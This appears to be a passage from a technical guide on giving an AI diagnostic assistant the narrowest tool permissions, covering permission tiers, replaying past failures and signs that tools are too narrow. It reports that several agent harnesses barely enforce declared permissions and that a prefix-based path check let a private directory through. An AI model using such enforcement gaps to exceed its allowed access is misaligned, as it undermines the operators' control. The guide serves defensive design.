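| `specialist` | coding and analysis | reading and writing | yes |
| `orchestrator` | coordinating other agents | unrestricted | yes |

The import assistant fits in `readonly`, or in `scribe` if it should save its diagnosis as a file. The tiers make a useful default because someone has to justify moving an agent to a higher one. But they put analysis in the same tier as coding, so an agent that only has to count errors would get a shell and permission to write. A counting tool or an emulated shell would avoid this.

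When a developer installs an agent, ordinary code checks its tier and rejects a definition that lists more tools than the tier allows. Enforcement while the agent runs depends on the harness. Madatha reports that Claude Code rejects calls to tools outside the agent's list, while Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro barely enforce the agent's declared permissions or don't enforce them at all. In those harnesses, an agent labelled `readonly` may still have a working shell, so the engineer should check by asking the agent to run a harmless command.

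The path check for `scribe` in Madatha's pseudocode also needs care because it accepts any path that starts with an allowed one, the mistake that let `/srv/app/logs-private` through. When Madatha deliberately broke the rules in tests, the checks worked as specified, but nobody has yet measured whether the system helps developers.

### Choosing tools for the import assistant

The engineer can settle the question with past failures whose causes are known:

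1. **Collect the cases.** The engineer takes the last twenty failed imports and notes what it took to diagnose each one. Suppose fourteen needed only reading, four needed counts or old compressed logs, one needed the free disk space and one needed a test run.
2. **Separate diagnosis from repair.** Afterwards someone corrected a setting or restarted the import in most of these cases. The engineer can keep doing that, so the assistant needs no tool for it.
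3. **Start with the five file tools.** They cover the fourteen cases.
4. **Add the narrowest tool for each need that recurs.** Here that means `count_messages`, support for compressed logs and `disk_space`. One test run in twenty failures doesn't justify building a runner.
5. **Replay the failures.** The assistant diagnoses each case several times from copies of the logs as they were that night, with `disk_space` returning the value from that night. The engineer then repeats this with a shell in a sandbox. With twenty cases, a difference of one or two could be chance, so it's more useful to read the sessions in which only the shell succeeded and see which operation made the difference.
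6. **Give it a broader tool only if the missing operations keep changing.** If they are all calculations over text, an emulated shell is enough. A real shell makes sense if the assistant has to run programs that nobody can name in advance, and then it needs a sandbox with read-only mounts and no network.

Given these numbers, the import assistant gets seven tools and no shell. If the job later included repairing the import's code, a separate coding agent with a sandboxed copy of the code would be better than giving the assistant a shell on the server.

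The choice also needs checking once the assistant is in use. Several signs suggest that its tools are too narrow:

- Its answers keep listing the same thing as something it couldn't check.
- It reads a log page by page to count something, or often uses up its session budget.
- The engineer regularly opens a terminal to finish the diagnosis, or pastes command output into the conversation.
- Someone has switched on a shell "just for today".

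The last of these is the most urgent, because the shell is likely to stay on. The engineer can check the harness's record of tool calls to see which commands people or the assistant ran. A few commands usually account for most of the calls, and the next tools to build are the ones that cover those. The engineer can also use the record to find and remove tools that nobody has used for months.
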